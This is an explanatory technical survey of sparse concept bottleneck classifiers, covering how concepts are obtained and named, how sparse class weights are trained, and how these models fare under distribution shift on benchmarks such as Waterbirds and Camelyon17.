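# Sparse concept bottleneck classifiers: readable concepts, accuracy, and robustness under distribution shift

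## What a sparse concept classifier is and what distribution shift does to it

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a classifier that first scores an input on a list of concepts, which are properties a person can name and check, such as "webbed feet" or "striped wing". It then computes the class from those scores alone. In a sparse concept bottleneck classifier, each decision depends on only a few concepts, so a person can read the whole basis for it in a line or two. Most of the research is on images, but the method also works for text, for instance in judging whether a restaurant review is favourable.

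In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) illustrate the appeal of a CBM with the example of a radiologist who uses a model to grade arthritis from a knee x-ray. An ordinary neural network gives her only a grade. A CBM also shows her that it scored "bone spur" as present. If the spur is an artefact of the image, she can change that score to absent and get a new grade. Researchers call correcting a concept score for one input at test time an intervention.

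Classifiers that work through concepts existed before the name "concept bottleneck". In 2009 Lampert and colleagues built a system that first predicted an animal's attributes and then inferred the species from them, so that it could recognise species for which it had no training images. Kumar and colleagues used attributes for face recognition in the same year. Neural networks trained to predict the class directly from pixels soon beat these systems on accuracy, and many researchers came to believe that working through concepts lowers accuracy. Koh and colleagues revived the design by resizing one layer of a standard network to have one unit per concept and adding a training penalty whenever a unit disagrees with the human label for its concept.

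"Concept Bottleneck Models" tests its classifiers on two datasets. One is CUB, which contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, and the paper uses 112 of its yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. The best bottleneck model misclassified 19.9% of the test birds, compared with 17.5% for the standard network. On the other dataset, of knee x-rays, the bottleneck model did slightly better than the standard network. Another dataset common in this literature is SUN, which contains photographs of scenes such as beaches and kitchens and has a version with attribute labels.

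Labeling every concept in every training image is expensive, which held the method back until vision-language models offered a substitute. These models, of which CLIP is the best known, embed images and text in one space, so a program can measure how well an image matches the words "webbed feet". *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, counts 2 papers on CBMs in 2020 and 50 in 2025.

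### From image to class

Recent models usually start from a backbone, a large pretrained network φ that turns an input x into a list of d numbers, φ(x), known as the embedding. Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts*, write everything after that in one line:

class scores = W C φ(x) + b

The concept layer C has one row for each of m concepts, and each row is a direction in embedding space. Multiplying C by φ(x) gives m concept scores, each of which measures how far the embedding points in that concept's direction. W holds the class weights, with one row per class and one column per concept, and b adds a constant (the bias) to each class's score. The classifier predicts the class with the highest score. With a CLIP backbone that produces 768 numbers and CUB's 112 concepts and 200 species, C is a 112 × 768 matrix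 and W is a 200 × 112 matrix, which makes 22,400 class weights.

The product W C is a single matrix that acts on the embedding, so a CBM of this form is a linear classifier. Its natural baseline is the linear probe, a linear classifier trained directly on the embedding without concepts. The only structural difference is that the CBM's weights must be combinations of the named directions in C. With 112 concepts and an embedding of 768 numbers, this limits which classifiers the CBM can represent. With thousands of concepts, which is common when a vision-language model supplies the scores, it may not limit them, because if the rows of C span the embedding space, some W reproduces any given linear probe exactly, with concept names attached. The restriction then comes from requiring W to be sparse.

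### Two kinds of sparsity

Weight sparsity means that most entries of W are zero, so each class depends on few concepts. The usual measure is the number of effective concepts (NEC), which is the average number of non-zero weights per class. A CUB classifier with an NEC of 5 has 1,000 non-zero weights out of 22,400. Anyone can list the concepts it uses to recognise a puffin without running it on an image.

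Per-input sparsity means that most concepts are switched off for a given input. *Clarity* (Panousis and Marcos, 2026) describes models that do this with a mask, a list of zeros and ones computed for each image, which multiplies the concepts' contributions before they reach the class score. The explanation of one photograph is then short, but W may be dense, and the model can give two photographs of puffins the same label using different concepts. The mask also breaks the equivalence with a linear probe, because the model no longer applies one fixed matrix to every embedding. Some methods impose both kinds of sparsity. Both are meant to make explanations easier to understand. *Clarity* cites 2023 work by Ramaswamy and colleagues, who found that large concept sets can make a CBM unintelligible and that people prefer a handful of concepts per explanation.

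### A classifier that relies on the water

For example, a classifier might tell waterbirds from landbirds using three concepts. Its waterbird score is a weighted sum of webbed feet (weight +1), hooked bill (+1) and water background (+3), plus a bias of −2.5. It predicts "waterbird" if the score is positive and "landbird" if it is negative. Real concept scores are usually continuous, but in this example each concept is either 0 or 1. The example also assumes that every waterbird has webbed feet and a hooked bill, and that no landbird has either.

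| Image | Webbed feet | Hooked bill | Water background | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 1 | 1 | 1 | +2.5 | waterbird (right) |
| Waterbird on land | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | landbird (wrong) |
| Landbird on water | 0 | 0 | 1 | +0.5 | waterbird (wrong) |
| Landbird on land | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2.5 | landbird (right) |

Every concept score in the table is correct. The fault is entirely in the class weights, which give the background more influence than the bird's two features combined. In a linear probe, the same fault would be spread over 768 unnamed weights.

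The invented weights mirror a real dataset, Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of CUB photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear against water and 95% of landbirds against land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land, so a training procedure that rewards average accuracy gives very little reward for classifying them correctly. The classifier in the table would be 95% accurate on data with these proportions, 50% accurate on a test set with backgrounds split evenly, and wrong on every image if all backgrounds were swapped.

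### What can shift

This drop is an effect of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on (the source) and the data it is later used on (the target). Here, "water background" is a shortcut concept, meaning that it predicts the class in the source data but not in the target data.

Choi and colleagues divide shifts by what happens to the concepts. A low-level shift, such as noise or blur, leaves the concepts present in the image the same. A concept-level shift changes which concepts occur, or which occur together, while the right class stays the same, as when a duck walks onto a lawn. In their formal version, a low-level shift leaves the distribution of concept scores unchanged, while a concept-level shift alters it but should leave the distribution of predictions alone. These equations describe a model that behaves as it should. A real one can break them at three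 points in the formula:

- Noise changes φ(x) and with it the concept scores, although the bird has not changed. If a blurred lawn scores as water, the landbird on land in the table goes from −2.5 to +0.5.
- The concept scores stay correct, but W relies on a combination that no longer holds. This is what goes wrong in the table.
- The list of concepts is incomplete, so that no W could work on source and target alike. A list that contained only "water background" would be such a case.

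Average accuracy can hide these failures, so studies of shift also report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Sagawa and colleagues form four groups on Waterbirds, one for each pairing of bird and background. A standard neural network without concepts reached 97.3% on average, with groups weighted by their share of the training data, and 60.0% on its worst group. Choi and colleagues use the same term for the lowest accuracy on any one class. On data with the 95-to-5 split, the classifier in the table has a worst-group accuracy of 0% by the first definition and 95% by the second, so figures from different papers are comparable only when the groups are the same.

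Waterbirds has more than one version. Sagawa and colleagues test on evenly split backgrounds. Choi and colleagues use a much harsher test, making the link between bird and background perfect in the source data and completely reversing it in the target data.

*MetaShift* (Liang and Zou, 2022) provides concept-level shifts in unedited photographs. It sorts existing annotated images into 12,868 sets across 410 classes by what else is in the picture, such as cats with a sink or dogs beside a bench. In the version that Choi and colleagues use, the source images show cats with sofas or beds and dogs with benches or bikes, and the target images show both animals with shelves. Liang and Zou also varied the size of the shift by training ordinary classifiers, again without concepts, on dogs in contexts increasingly different from those in a fixed test set of dogs with shelves. Accuracy under standard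 training fell from 84.4% to 24.0%. Guessing between cat and dog would give 50%, so at the largest shift the context was misleading the model.

The usual test for low-level shift is CIFAR-10-C, from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). It applies 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, at five levels of severity to the small images of CIFAR-10, which show ten classes such as cats, dogs and airplanes. Choi and colleagues use only the second-mildest level because the harshest one reduced the backbone's accuracy too much for their purposes.

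Camelyon17 contains a shift that arose in practice, from differences between hospitals. The task is to say whether a small patch of lymph-node tissue contains tumour, and the slides come from five hospitals that differ in staining and equipment. The training set has 302,436 patches from three of the hospitals, and the shifted test set has 85,054 from another (*Accuracy on the Line*, 2021). Choi and colleagues compare this to a low-level shift, though a change of hospital may not fit either category neatly. Results on such data deserve particular weight because robustness to artificial shifts may not carry over to those that arise in practice, as Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) warn in *WILDS*, the collection of benchmarks that includes this version of Camelyon17. The shifts in CIFAR-10-C and Waterbirds are both artificial.

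### The two disputes

Researchers disagree about how much accuracy a classifier loses by being readable. If the concepts omit anything in the input that bears on the class, Knab and colleagues note, that information is either lost, which lowers accuracy, or leaks through the concept scores, meaning that the scores carry class information beyond what the named concepts mean. A model that leaks can be accurate and sparse while its explanations are false. Attribute-based systems raised the same concern earlier. Panousis and Marcos cite a 2014 finding by Lampert and colleagues that classifiers often predicted an attribute well from the surrounding context, without detecting the attribute itself. CUB has a related weakness. Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the same concept labels by majority vote, so a label records what the species usually looks like, even if the feature is not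 visible in the photograph.

The other dispute is whether readability brings robustness. Koh and colleagues argued that it can. Many species share a concept such as a red wing, so the concept appears in training against many backgrounds and is harder to confuse with any one of them than a species is. Their models made fewer errors than a standard network when the backgrounds changed, but they added that this depends on the concepts and the shift, and that there is no reason to expect it from an arbitrary set of concepts. Choi and colleagues, working with newer backbones, concluded that concept-based predictions are not inherently more robust. Even if they are right, it could still be true that readability makes failures easier to fix. The classifier in the table fails as badly as any black box would, but anyone who reads its three weights can see what to change.

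## How the concepts are obtained and scored

Reading the three weights in the waterbird example helps only if the score named "water background" really measures water in the background. That depends on how the designers built the concept layer, the matrix C in the formula. Knab and colleagues separate choosing and defining the concepts from grounding them, which means connecting each concept to a pattern in the input so that a program can score it. Many methods start from a list of names and then look for a way to detect each one, but the detector may respond to something else. Other methods find recurring patterns in the backbone's embeddings and name them afterwards, so the name may not fit the pattern.

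### Labels from people

Koh and colleagues trained on images that came with both a class label and human concept labels. For the knee x-rays, radiologists had graded ten properties of each image, such as bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint space. The model has two parts: g computes concept scores from the image, and f computes the class from the concept scores. They compared three ways of training them:

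- **Independent:** g learns to predict the human labels from the image, and f separately learns to predict the class from the true labels. The two parts meet only at test time, when f receives g's predictions in place of the labels.
- **Sequential:** g learns as before, and f then learns from the scores that g actually produces. This lets f adapt to concepts that g predicts badly.
- **Joint:** g and f learn together, by minimising the following quantity summed over all training images:

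class loss + λ × (sum of the concept losses)

Each loss measures how far a prediction lies from its label, and λ sets how much the concept labels count. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network that ignores the concepts. As λ grows very large, joint training becomes sequential training. Koh and colleagues used λ = 1 for the x-rays and λ = 0.01 for the birds. The bird model sums the losses for 112 concepts, so even λ = 0.01 gives them a combined weight of 1.12, compared with 1 for the class loss.

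Here people write the concept names and label the images with them, so names and scores are connected as directly as in any method. Joint training weakens this connection slightly, because the concept predictor g can move a score away from its label wherever this lowers the class loss by more than it raises the concept loss.

CUB's labels can also be wrong for a particular image, because they describe the species rather than the photograph. A crow whose wings are out of frame is still labelled "black wings", so a network can score well by recognising crows and predicting black wings. Testing it on new photographs with the same kind of labels would not expose this. Koh and colleagues acknowledge more generally, in a footnote, that a model that has learned spurious correlations can still reach high concept accuracy if the validation set is skewed.

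### Directions fitted to example images

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, removed the need to label the training set with concepts. They start from a pretrained backbone and leave it unchanged. For a concept such as "stripes", they collect images with and without stripes and run them through the backbone. They then fit a linear support vector machine, which separates the two groups of outputs with a flat boundary and as wide a margin as possible. The vector perpendicular to this boundary, pointing from "no stripes" towards "stripes", becomes the concept's row cᵢ in C. Kim and colleagues introduced such vectors in 2018 as a tool for analysing trained networks and called them concept activation vectors.

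The concept score for a new image is

scoreᵢ = ⟨φ(x), cᵢ⟩ / ‖cᵢ‖²

which is the inner product of the embedding with the concept vector, divided by the vector's squared length. Yuksekgonul and colleagues used 50 pairs of images per concept, and the images can come from a different dataset than the one the classifier is for. For a classifier of skin lesions, they took eight concepts, among them "blue-whitish veil", from a separate collection in which those features were already labelled.

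The method works well only if the backbone encodes the concept well. Koh and colleagues had tried a similar approach, fitting linear predictors of bird attributes to the internal features of a standard network trained to recognise birds. These predictors got 9.3% of the attribute labels wrong, compared with a little over 3% for networks trained on the concept labels from the start. A network can evidently learn to tell birds apart well without having a clean direction for each attribute people use to describe them.

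In this method a person names the concept, but the example images determine what the vector measures. If most of the striped images show zebras, the boundary may separate zebras from everything else, even though the concept is still named "stripes". *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (Schrodi, Schur and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier findings that the choice of examples changes the vectors and that the vectors can mix several concepts.

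The scoring formula also causes a problem because it computes each score separately even when the directions overlap. Suppose the vectors for "grass" and "cow" both have length 1 and meet at an angle of 60 degrees. An embedding that lies exactly along "grass" and scores 1 on it will also score 0.5 on "cow", even if the picture contains no cow.

If the backbone is CLIP, example images are unnecessary, because CLIP's embedding of the word "stripes" can serve as that concept's row of C. Yuksekgonul and colleagues took the words from ConceptNet, a public graph of everyday facts such as "a cat has whiskers", by collecting whatever the graph links to each class through relations like "has a" or "is part of". This gave 206 concepts for the ten classes of CIFAR-10. The quality of each concept then depends on how well CLIP represents the word, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues warn that CLIP is less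 reliable for specialised concepts such as "blue-whitish veil".

### Lists written by a language model

Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, automated the choice of concepts as well, and made CLIP's scores usable with other backbones. They prompted GPT-3, a large language model from OpenAI, for three lists per class: the most important features for recognising it, the things most commonly seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. They ran each prompt twice, pooled the answers, and then deleted concepts that met any of these conditions:

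- The concept is longer than 30 characters.
- Its text embedding has a cosine similarity above 0.85 to the name of a class. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.) An explanation that says an image is a duck because it shows a duck would be useless.
- Its similarity to a concept already on the list is above 0.9.
- Its five highest CLIP scores on the training images average below a cut-off, which Oikarinen and colleagues set for each dataset. This is meant to remove concepts that the images do not contain.

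The next step is to score every training image on every remaining concept with CLIP. For each concept this gives a list p with one number per image. The concept layer sits on a different backbone, for instance a network trained only on birds, and produces its own list q for the same images. Training adjusts C so that q follows p as closely as possible for every concept. To compare the two lists, Oikarinen and colleagues rescale each to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, raise every entry to the third power, and take the cosine similarity of the results:

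similarity = cos(q³, p³)

Cubing the values makes the images that stand out dominate the comparison. An image three standard deviations above the mean gets an entry of 27, while an image one standard deviation above gets 1. This suits concepts that are clearly visible in a few images and absent from the rest. After training, Oikarinen and colleagues deleted any concept whose similarity on validation images was below 0.45, a threshold they picked by hand. The final lists ranged from 128 concepts for CIFAR-10 to 4,505 for ImageNet, a dataset of everyday objects and animals in 1,000 classes.

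GPT-3 supplies the concept names and CLIP supplies the scores to imitate, but no person looks at the images to see whether the scores match the names. The check at 0.45 compares the new layer only with CLIP, so it cannot detect CLIP's own errors. If CLIP gives high scores for "webbed feet" to any picture with water in it, a layer that copies this mistake will pass.

The lists can also contain concepts that no photograph could show. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, found "loud music" and "location" among the concepts of the label-free model. The prompt about things commonly seen around a class matters for distribution shift because it can produce the kind of shortcut concept that made the waterbird classifier fail. For a duck, "water" is a natural answer. Oikarinen and colleagues used only the prompt about important features for CUB.

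### Labels from an object detector

Srivastava and colleagues look for evidence that each concept is visible in the image. They keep the language model's list of concepts for each class and add Grounding DINO, an object detector that takes a phrase and draws boxes around whatever matches it, each with a confidence value. For every training image, they prompt the detector with the concepts listed for that image's class and discard the boxes below a confidence threshold. A concept is labeled 1 for the image if at least one of its boxes remains, and 0 otherwise. They drop any concept that has no remaining boxes in the entire dataset, which should remove concepts that can't be seen, such as "loud music".

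The result is a dataset with yes-or-no concept labels, like the ones Koh and colleagues had from people, and training is again supervised. For a concept with label o and predicted probability p, the loss is binary cross-entropy:

−[o log p + (1 − o) log(1 − p)]

If the concept is present, a prediction of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a prediction of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. Srivastava and colleagues also crop some training images to a single box and mark only that box's concept as present. This encourages the layer to recognise a striped wing from the wing rather than from the pond behind it, but a crop of a wing may also show brown feathers, which are then marked as absent even though they are visible.

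This is the first method covered here that needs no human labels yet requires a concept's name to match a particular region of the image. The detector can still box the wrong thing. A less obvious weakness is that the prompts depend on the class. If the language model lists "webbed feet" for ducks but not for gulls, a gull with visible webbed feet gets the label 0 because the detector was never prompted to look for them. The labels therefore give the concept layer information about the class that is not in the image, which De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, identify as a source of leakage.

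### Patterns already in the backbone

A list written in advance may contain concepts that the backbone does not encode, and may miss others that it does. Schrodi and colleagues therefore work in the opposite order. They collect the embeddings of n images as the rows of a matrix A and look for two smaller matrices whose product comes close to it:

A ≈ U Vᵀ

Each column of V is a direction in embedding space that serves as a candidate concept, and each row of U gives the amount of each direction in one image. The fit minimises the squared difference between the image embeddings and their reconstruction from U and V. Several familiar techniques solve this problem under different restrictions. K-means clustering assigns each image exactly one direction. Principal component analysis requires the directions to be perpendicular. Non-negative matrix factorisation allows no negative numbers in either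 matrix, so directions cannot cancel one another.

Schrodi and colleagues use non-negative matrix factorisation to obtain the concepts. They score an image on each concept by the normalised cosine similarity between the image's embedding and the concept's direction, then apply a gate that switches most concepts off.

The directions have numbers instead of names. Concept 1985, for example, seems to stand for a saw blade, because when Schrodi and colleagues removed the blade from a picture of a chainsaw, the picture's similarity to that concept fell sharply. Editing an image this way tests a name better than looking at more pictures does, but they show it for only two images. In the other, they removed the head and neck of an ostrich.

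### Sparse autoencoders

The tool that later work has mostly used for this job is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). It is a small network that rewrites an embedding as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) sets out the form now in use on frozen vision backbones, which comes to three lines:

a = ReLU(E(φ(x) − u) + v)

z = TopK(a)

φ̂(x) = D z + u

The encoder E has one row per feature, and has many more features than the d numbers in the embedding. The vectors u and v are learned offsets. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a holds one non-negative activation per feature. TopK keeps the k largest activations and sets the others to zero. Each column of the decoder D is the direction that one feature contributes, and the last line adds these up into an approximation φ̂(x) of the original embedding. Training minimises the squared error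 ‖φ(x) − φ̂(x)‖² over many images and needs no labels.

Suppose an SAE has six features and k = 2, and an image produces the activations (0.2, 3.1, 0, 1.4, 0.1, 0.9). TopK keeps the two largest, giving (0, 3.1, 0, 1.4, 0, 0). The reconstruction is 3.1 times the second column of D, plus 1.4 times the fourth column, plus u. If z is used as the concept scores, TopK guarantees per-input sparsity, and four of the six concepts score zero for this image.

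In *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013), Makhzani and Frey proposed keeping only the k largest activations, a rule known as TopK. Many SAEs before 2024 instead added a penalty to the reconstruction error, equal to λ times the sum of the activations. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues returned to TopK, partly because the penalty pulls every activation towards zero, including those that should be large, and controls the number of active features only indirectly, through trial and error with λ. They applied their SAEs to language models, and the largest SAE had 16 million features.

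The fixed k is also a limitation, because a picture of an empty sky is allowed as many activations as one of a crowded kitchen. *Beyond the Hard Budget* proposes adding two penalties that make the activations sparser before TopK applies.

Features in large SAEs can also stop activating altogether. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% did so when nothing was done to prevent it. They reduced this to 7% in their largest model by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term that trains inactive features to reconstruct the remaining error.

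The training objective does not require features to match human concepts or words. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with k = 1 could reconstruct every embedding perfectly by having a separate feature for each, but the features would be meaningless. Researchers have observed that SAE features often look like concepts, but each feature still needs to be checked.

### Naming what an autoencoder finds

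In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) built a CBM on SAE features that took almost no extra work to name. They trained the SAE on CLIP embeddings, so every column of D is a direction in CLIP's shared image-text space. They embedded the 20,000 most frequent English words with CLIP's text encoder and gave each feature the word whose embedding was closest to its column. They then used the named features, unchanged, as the concept layer for several classification tasks.

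This procedure returns a word for every feature, even when no word fits. The vocabulary consists of single words, so the procedure cannot return "striped wing". Rao and colleagues asked people to look at the images that activated a feature most strongly and judge whether they had something in common and whether the word described it. When a feature's direction was further from the chosen word, the images were less consistent and the name was less accurate. Low similarity between the direction and the word can therefore serve as a warning that the name may be inaccurate. Rao and colleagues expect a larger vocabulary to help. The method requires CLIP or a similar backbone.

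Researchers often name a feature by collecting the images or texts that activate it and asking a language model what they have in common. *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026) says this is the most common approach because an SAE can have more than 100,000 features, too many to name by hand.

Names produced this way tend to be too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a language-model feature that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "stop" scored highly on an existing automatic measure because it fits every case where the feature is active, even though the feature is inactive for most other uses of the word. A visual feature for white bars on dark wings could similarly get the name "wings". Every image in the sample would show wings, so the error would appear only in images where the feature is inactive.

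### Current practice

Knab and colleagues' table of methods lists ten papers from 2025 that still take both the concepts and their labels from human-annotated datasets. Where such datasets do not exist, pretrained models now supply most of the concepts and labels, and the newest pipelines use an SAE to propose concepts but do not rely on its unmodified features.

In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features on CLIP embeddings of ImageNet photographs. They named each feature with CLIP-Dissect, which compares a feature's activations across many images with CLIP's scores for a list of phrases. They used the strength of the match to measure interpretability.

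They also tested whether a feature's name matches its effect. They gave a blank white image to a model that answers questions about images, set one feature to a fixed high value, and had the model describe the image in one word. They considered the feature more steerable the closer that word was in meaning to the feature's name.

Only 19% of the features scored above average on both measures. Because the threshold is relative, this is not the share that works in any absolute sense, and two unrelated measures could easily give a similar figure. Of the features with an above-average match to their name, 49% were also above average in steering the output towards it, compared with 41% of the remaining features. A good match between images and name is therefore a surprisingly weak predictor of whether the feature has the effect its name suggests.

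Coverage was also uneven. The SAE had features for 96% of a standard list of about 1,200 visual concepts, but only 55% of a list of 7,827 concepts related to ImageNet, the dataset it was trained on. CLIP-Dissect also made these matches, so its errors affect both percentages.

Kulkarni and colleagues mix learned features with concepts that a user names in advance. They delete the features with the lowest combined scores and add new units for the named concepts. They then train the new units to restore the lost reconstruction quality, match the named concepts, and have the expected effect when someone changes them. They built this method for steering chat models and image generators, so a classifier would still need class weights on top.

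Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), in *Concepts from Representations*, use the SAE only to generate names. Their method, PCBM-ReD, works as follows:

1. An SAE finds features in CLIP's image embeddings.
2. For each feature, a multimodal model (a language model that also accepts images) describes the images that activate it most strongly, and a language model condenses the descriptions into candidate concepts.
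3. The language model rates the candidates. Its instructions are to give high ratings only to concepts that are visible, useful for telling the classes apart, and free of shortcuts such as backgrounds. Low-rated candidates drop out.
4. A selection algorithm adds one concept at a time, each time taking the one whose text embedding most improves the reconstruction of the image embeddings. It skips any concept that is a linear combination of those it already has.
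5. Each new image embedding is approximated as a weighted sum of a few of these text embeddings, and the weights are the concept scores.

The last step does not use the SAE's features. Each score measures how much a concept's text embedding, such as the one for "webbed feet", contributes to reconstructing the image's embedding. A wrong name for an SAE feature therefore does less damage than in the method of Rao and colleagues, because the classifier may lose a useful concept but does not gain a mislabelled feature.

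A concept's score still depends on where CLIP places the phrase, and now also on which other concepts are on the list. If "orange feet" is also listed, it may take over part of the weight. The prompt in step 2 instructs the multimodal model to describe features that help identify the image's category, which may not be what the SAE feature responded to. The rating in step 3 can remove a concept called "water", but it cannot detect whether CLIP's embedding of "webbed feet" also partly encodes water.

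De Santis and colleagues go further in treating names as provisional, calling a concept name "only a hypothesis" about what an SAE feature does. They start from a backbone already trained on the task, which need not be CLIP, and fit an SAE with at most four times as many features as the embedding has dimensions, to limit the computation needed in later steps. They delete features that almost never activate, as long as this barely changes the backbone's predictions.

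To name a feature, De Santis and colleagues show GPT-4.1, a multimodal model from OpenAI, ten images that activate it strongly, with the relevant regions highlighted, and ten that do not activate it. Half of the inactive images are random, and half are as similar as possible to the active ones. This partly solves the "wings" problem, because a name that fits both groups is clearly too broad. The prompt forbids class names, and the researchers merge features whose names mean nearly the same thing.

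They then discard the SAE's activations and build a new detector for each named concept. The multimodal model labels up to 1,000 images per concept as showing it or not. Half of these images activated the feature and half did not, and they are spread across the classes. This avoids a problem with the object-detector method, in which the labels for a gull image depended on the concept list for gulls. To reduce the number of queries, the model receives 25 images at a time in a five-by-five grid, which De Santis and colleagues found slightly less accurate than single images. They train a new concept layer on these labels with the same cross-entropy loss that Srivastava and colleagues used, skipping image-concept pairs that have no label.

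The concept score in the finished classifier is therefore based on the concept's name, and no longer on the feature the name was meant to describe. If GPT-4.1 misread the feature, the classifier can still contain a sound concept, but not one that the backbone was using.

Labelling can also introduce errors. Each grid is shown with a reference grid of the 25 images that activate the feature most, so the model may mark images that resemble the reference but lack the named property. Most of the images to be labelled are also extreme cases. For a common concept, they activate the feature either strongly or not at all, so the layer gets little training on cases in between, such as a wing half hidden by reeds.

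## How the decision is made to depend on few concepts

After the concept layer C is built, the next step is to train the class weights W. The simplest way is to fit them as an ordinary linear classifier, letting every class use every concept. But if the list of concepts is long, this classifier is no more restricted than a linear probe, whatever the concepts are.

### Why a dense bottleneck restricts nothing

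Let V be the weight matrix of a linear probe, with one row per class and d columns, one for each number in the embedding. Suppose that d of the m concept directions are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Stack these d directions into a square matrix C₁, which then has an inverse. Give their concepts the class weights V C₁⁻¹, and give every other concept a weight of 0. The result is

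W C = V C₁⁻¹ C₁ = V

so with the same bias, the CBM computes exactly the same class scores as the probe. Nothing in this argument depends on what the directions mean.

For example, suppose an embedding has only two numbers and the probe's weights for "puffin" are (3, 1). Suppose also that two concepts unrelated to puffins, "loud music" and "location", have directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). Since 2 × (1, 1) + 1 × (1, −1) = (3, 1), a CBM that gives "loud music" a weight of 2 and "location" a weight of 1 scores every image exactly as the probe does, so it is just as accurate even though its explanations are worthless.

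Srivastava and colleagues proved what happens when the directions are random and there are fewer than d of them. On average, the squared gap between the probe's score for a class and the best imitation built from m random concepts is at most

v (1 − m/d) ‖w‖²

where w holds the probe's weights for that class and v is the variance of the embeddings in the direction in which they vary most. The bound falls in a straight line as m grows and reaches zero at m = d. With an embedding of 768 numbers, 384 random concepts halve it. Srivastava and colleagues offer the theorem as an explanation for an earlier experiment, in which randomly chosen concepts came close to carefully chosen ones in accuracy once there were enough of them.

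Sparsity prevents this construction, because V C₁⁻¹ will usually have d non-zero weights for each class. If a class may use only five concepts, its weights on the embedding must be a combination of five named directions. This restriction is weaker when the list of concepts is long. The label-free model for ImageNet has 4,505 concepts, which give about 15 quadrillion possible sets of five. Training optimizes for prediction, so the names in the set it selects may not make sense for the class.

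### What a short list does for the reader

The other reason for sparsity is that people prefer a handful of concepts, as Ramaswamy and colleagues found. That preference does not show that people understand the model any better, but Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) tested something closer to understanding in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*. They kept the features of a trained image classifier and fitted two final layers to them, one dense and one sparse. Online annotators saw pictures representing five of the features that a layer used for some class, along with the features' weights but not the name of the class. They then picked which of three photographs they thought the model would rate highest for that class. They were right 63% of the time with the sparse layer and 36% with the dense layer, where guessing would give 33%. The features had no names in either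 case, so the gain came from sparsity alone.

For a short explanation to be accurate, most of the weights have to be exactly zero. Printing only the largest weights of a dense layer is not enough. Wong and colleagues tested this by comparing dense and sparse layers with only their top features kept, and then with those features removed. On ImageNet, the dense layer's accuracy fell from 74.0% to 58.5% when it kept only the ten features with the largest weights, and it still reached 55.2% with those ten removed. The sparse layer's accuracy fell only from 72.2% to 69.8% with its top ten, but dropped to 10.8% without them. The dense layer's top features mattered even less in a language model that classified text as positive or negative. The top five gave 53.1% accuracy, close to chance, while the remaining features gave 91.3%, so a reader would have learned almost nothing about how the model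 decides from a list of those five.

### A penalty that produces zeros

The usual way to get such zeros is the elastic net, an older method from statistics that several of the CBMs described so far use for their last step. With the concept layer frozen, training minimises

class loss + λ × [α × Σ|w| + (1 − α) × ½ Σw²]

over the class weights and biases. Both sums run over every entry w of W. The number λ sets how strong the penalty is, and α, between 0 and 1, divides it between the absolute values and the squares.

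Only the penalty on absolute values produces zeros, as an example with a single weight w illustrates. Suppose the class loss is ½(w − a)², so the best weight without a penalty is a. The table gives the best weight under each kind of penalty with λ = 0.5.

| Best weight without a penalty (a) | With the penalty 0.5 × \|w\| | With the penalty 0.5 × ½w² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
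| 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.33 |

In the first row, raising w from 0 to a tiny amount ε lowers the loss by about 0.3ε. The absolute-value penalty adds 0.5ε, so the total of loss and penalty rises and the weight stays at zero. The squared penalty adds only 0.25ε², which is negligible when ε is small, so a small enough move away from zero always lowers the total. A squared penalty therefore makes weights small without removing them. The absolute-value penalty also shrinks the weights it keeps, as the last row shows.

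The squared term handles concepts that duplicate each other. If "orange feet" and "orange legs" have identical scores, weights of 1 and 0 fit the data as well as weights of 0.5 and 0.5. The absolute values add up to 1 either way, but the squares add up to 1 for the first pair and 0.5 for the second, so the squared term is smaller when the weight is shared. Oikarinen and colleagues set α to 0.99, which leaves the squared term very little influence. If two concepts overlap without being identical, training may well keep the slightly better predictor and drop the other. The absence of "orange legs" from a class's list is therefore weak evidence that orange legs are irrelevant to the class.

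The penalty applies equally to all weights, so the concept scores have to be on a common scale. Otherwise a concept whose scores vary little would need a larger weight to have the same effect, and would be penalised more. Srivastava and colleagues therefore rescale each concept's scores using their mean and variance on the training set. A score of 0 then means that the image is average for the concept, and an image without the concept will usually have a negative score. A negative score multiplied by a negative weight counts in favour of the class, so an explanation can include concepts that are absent from the image.

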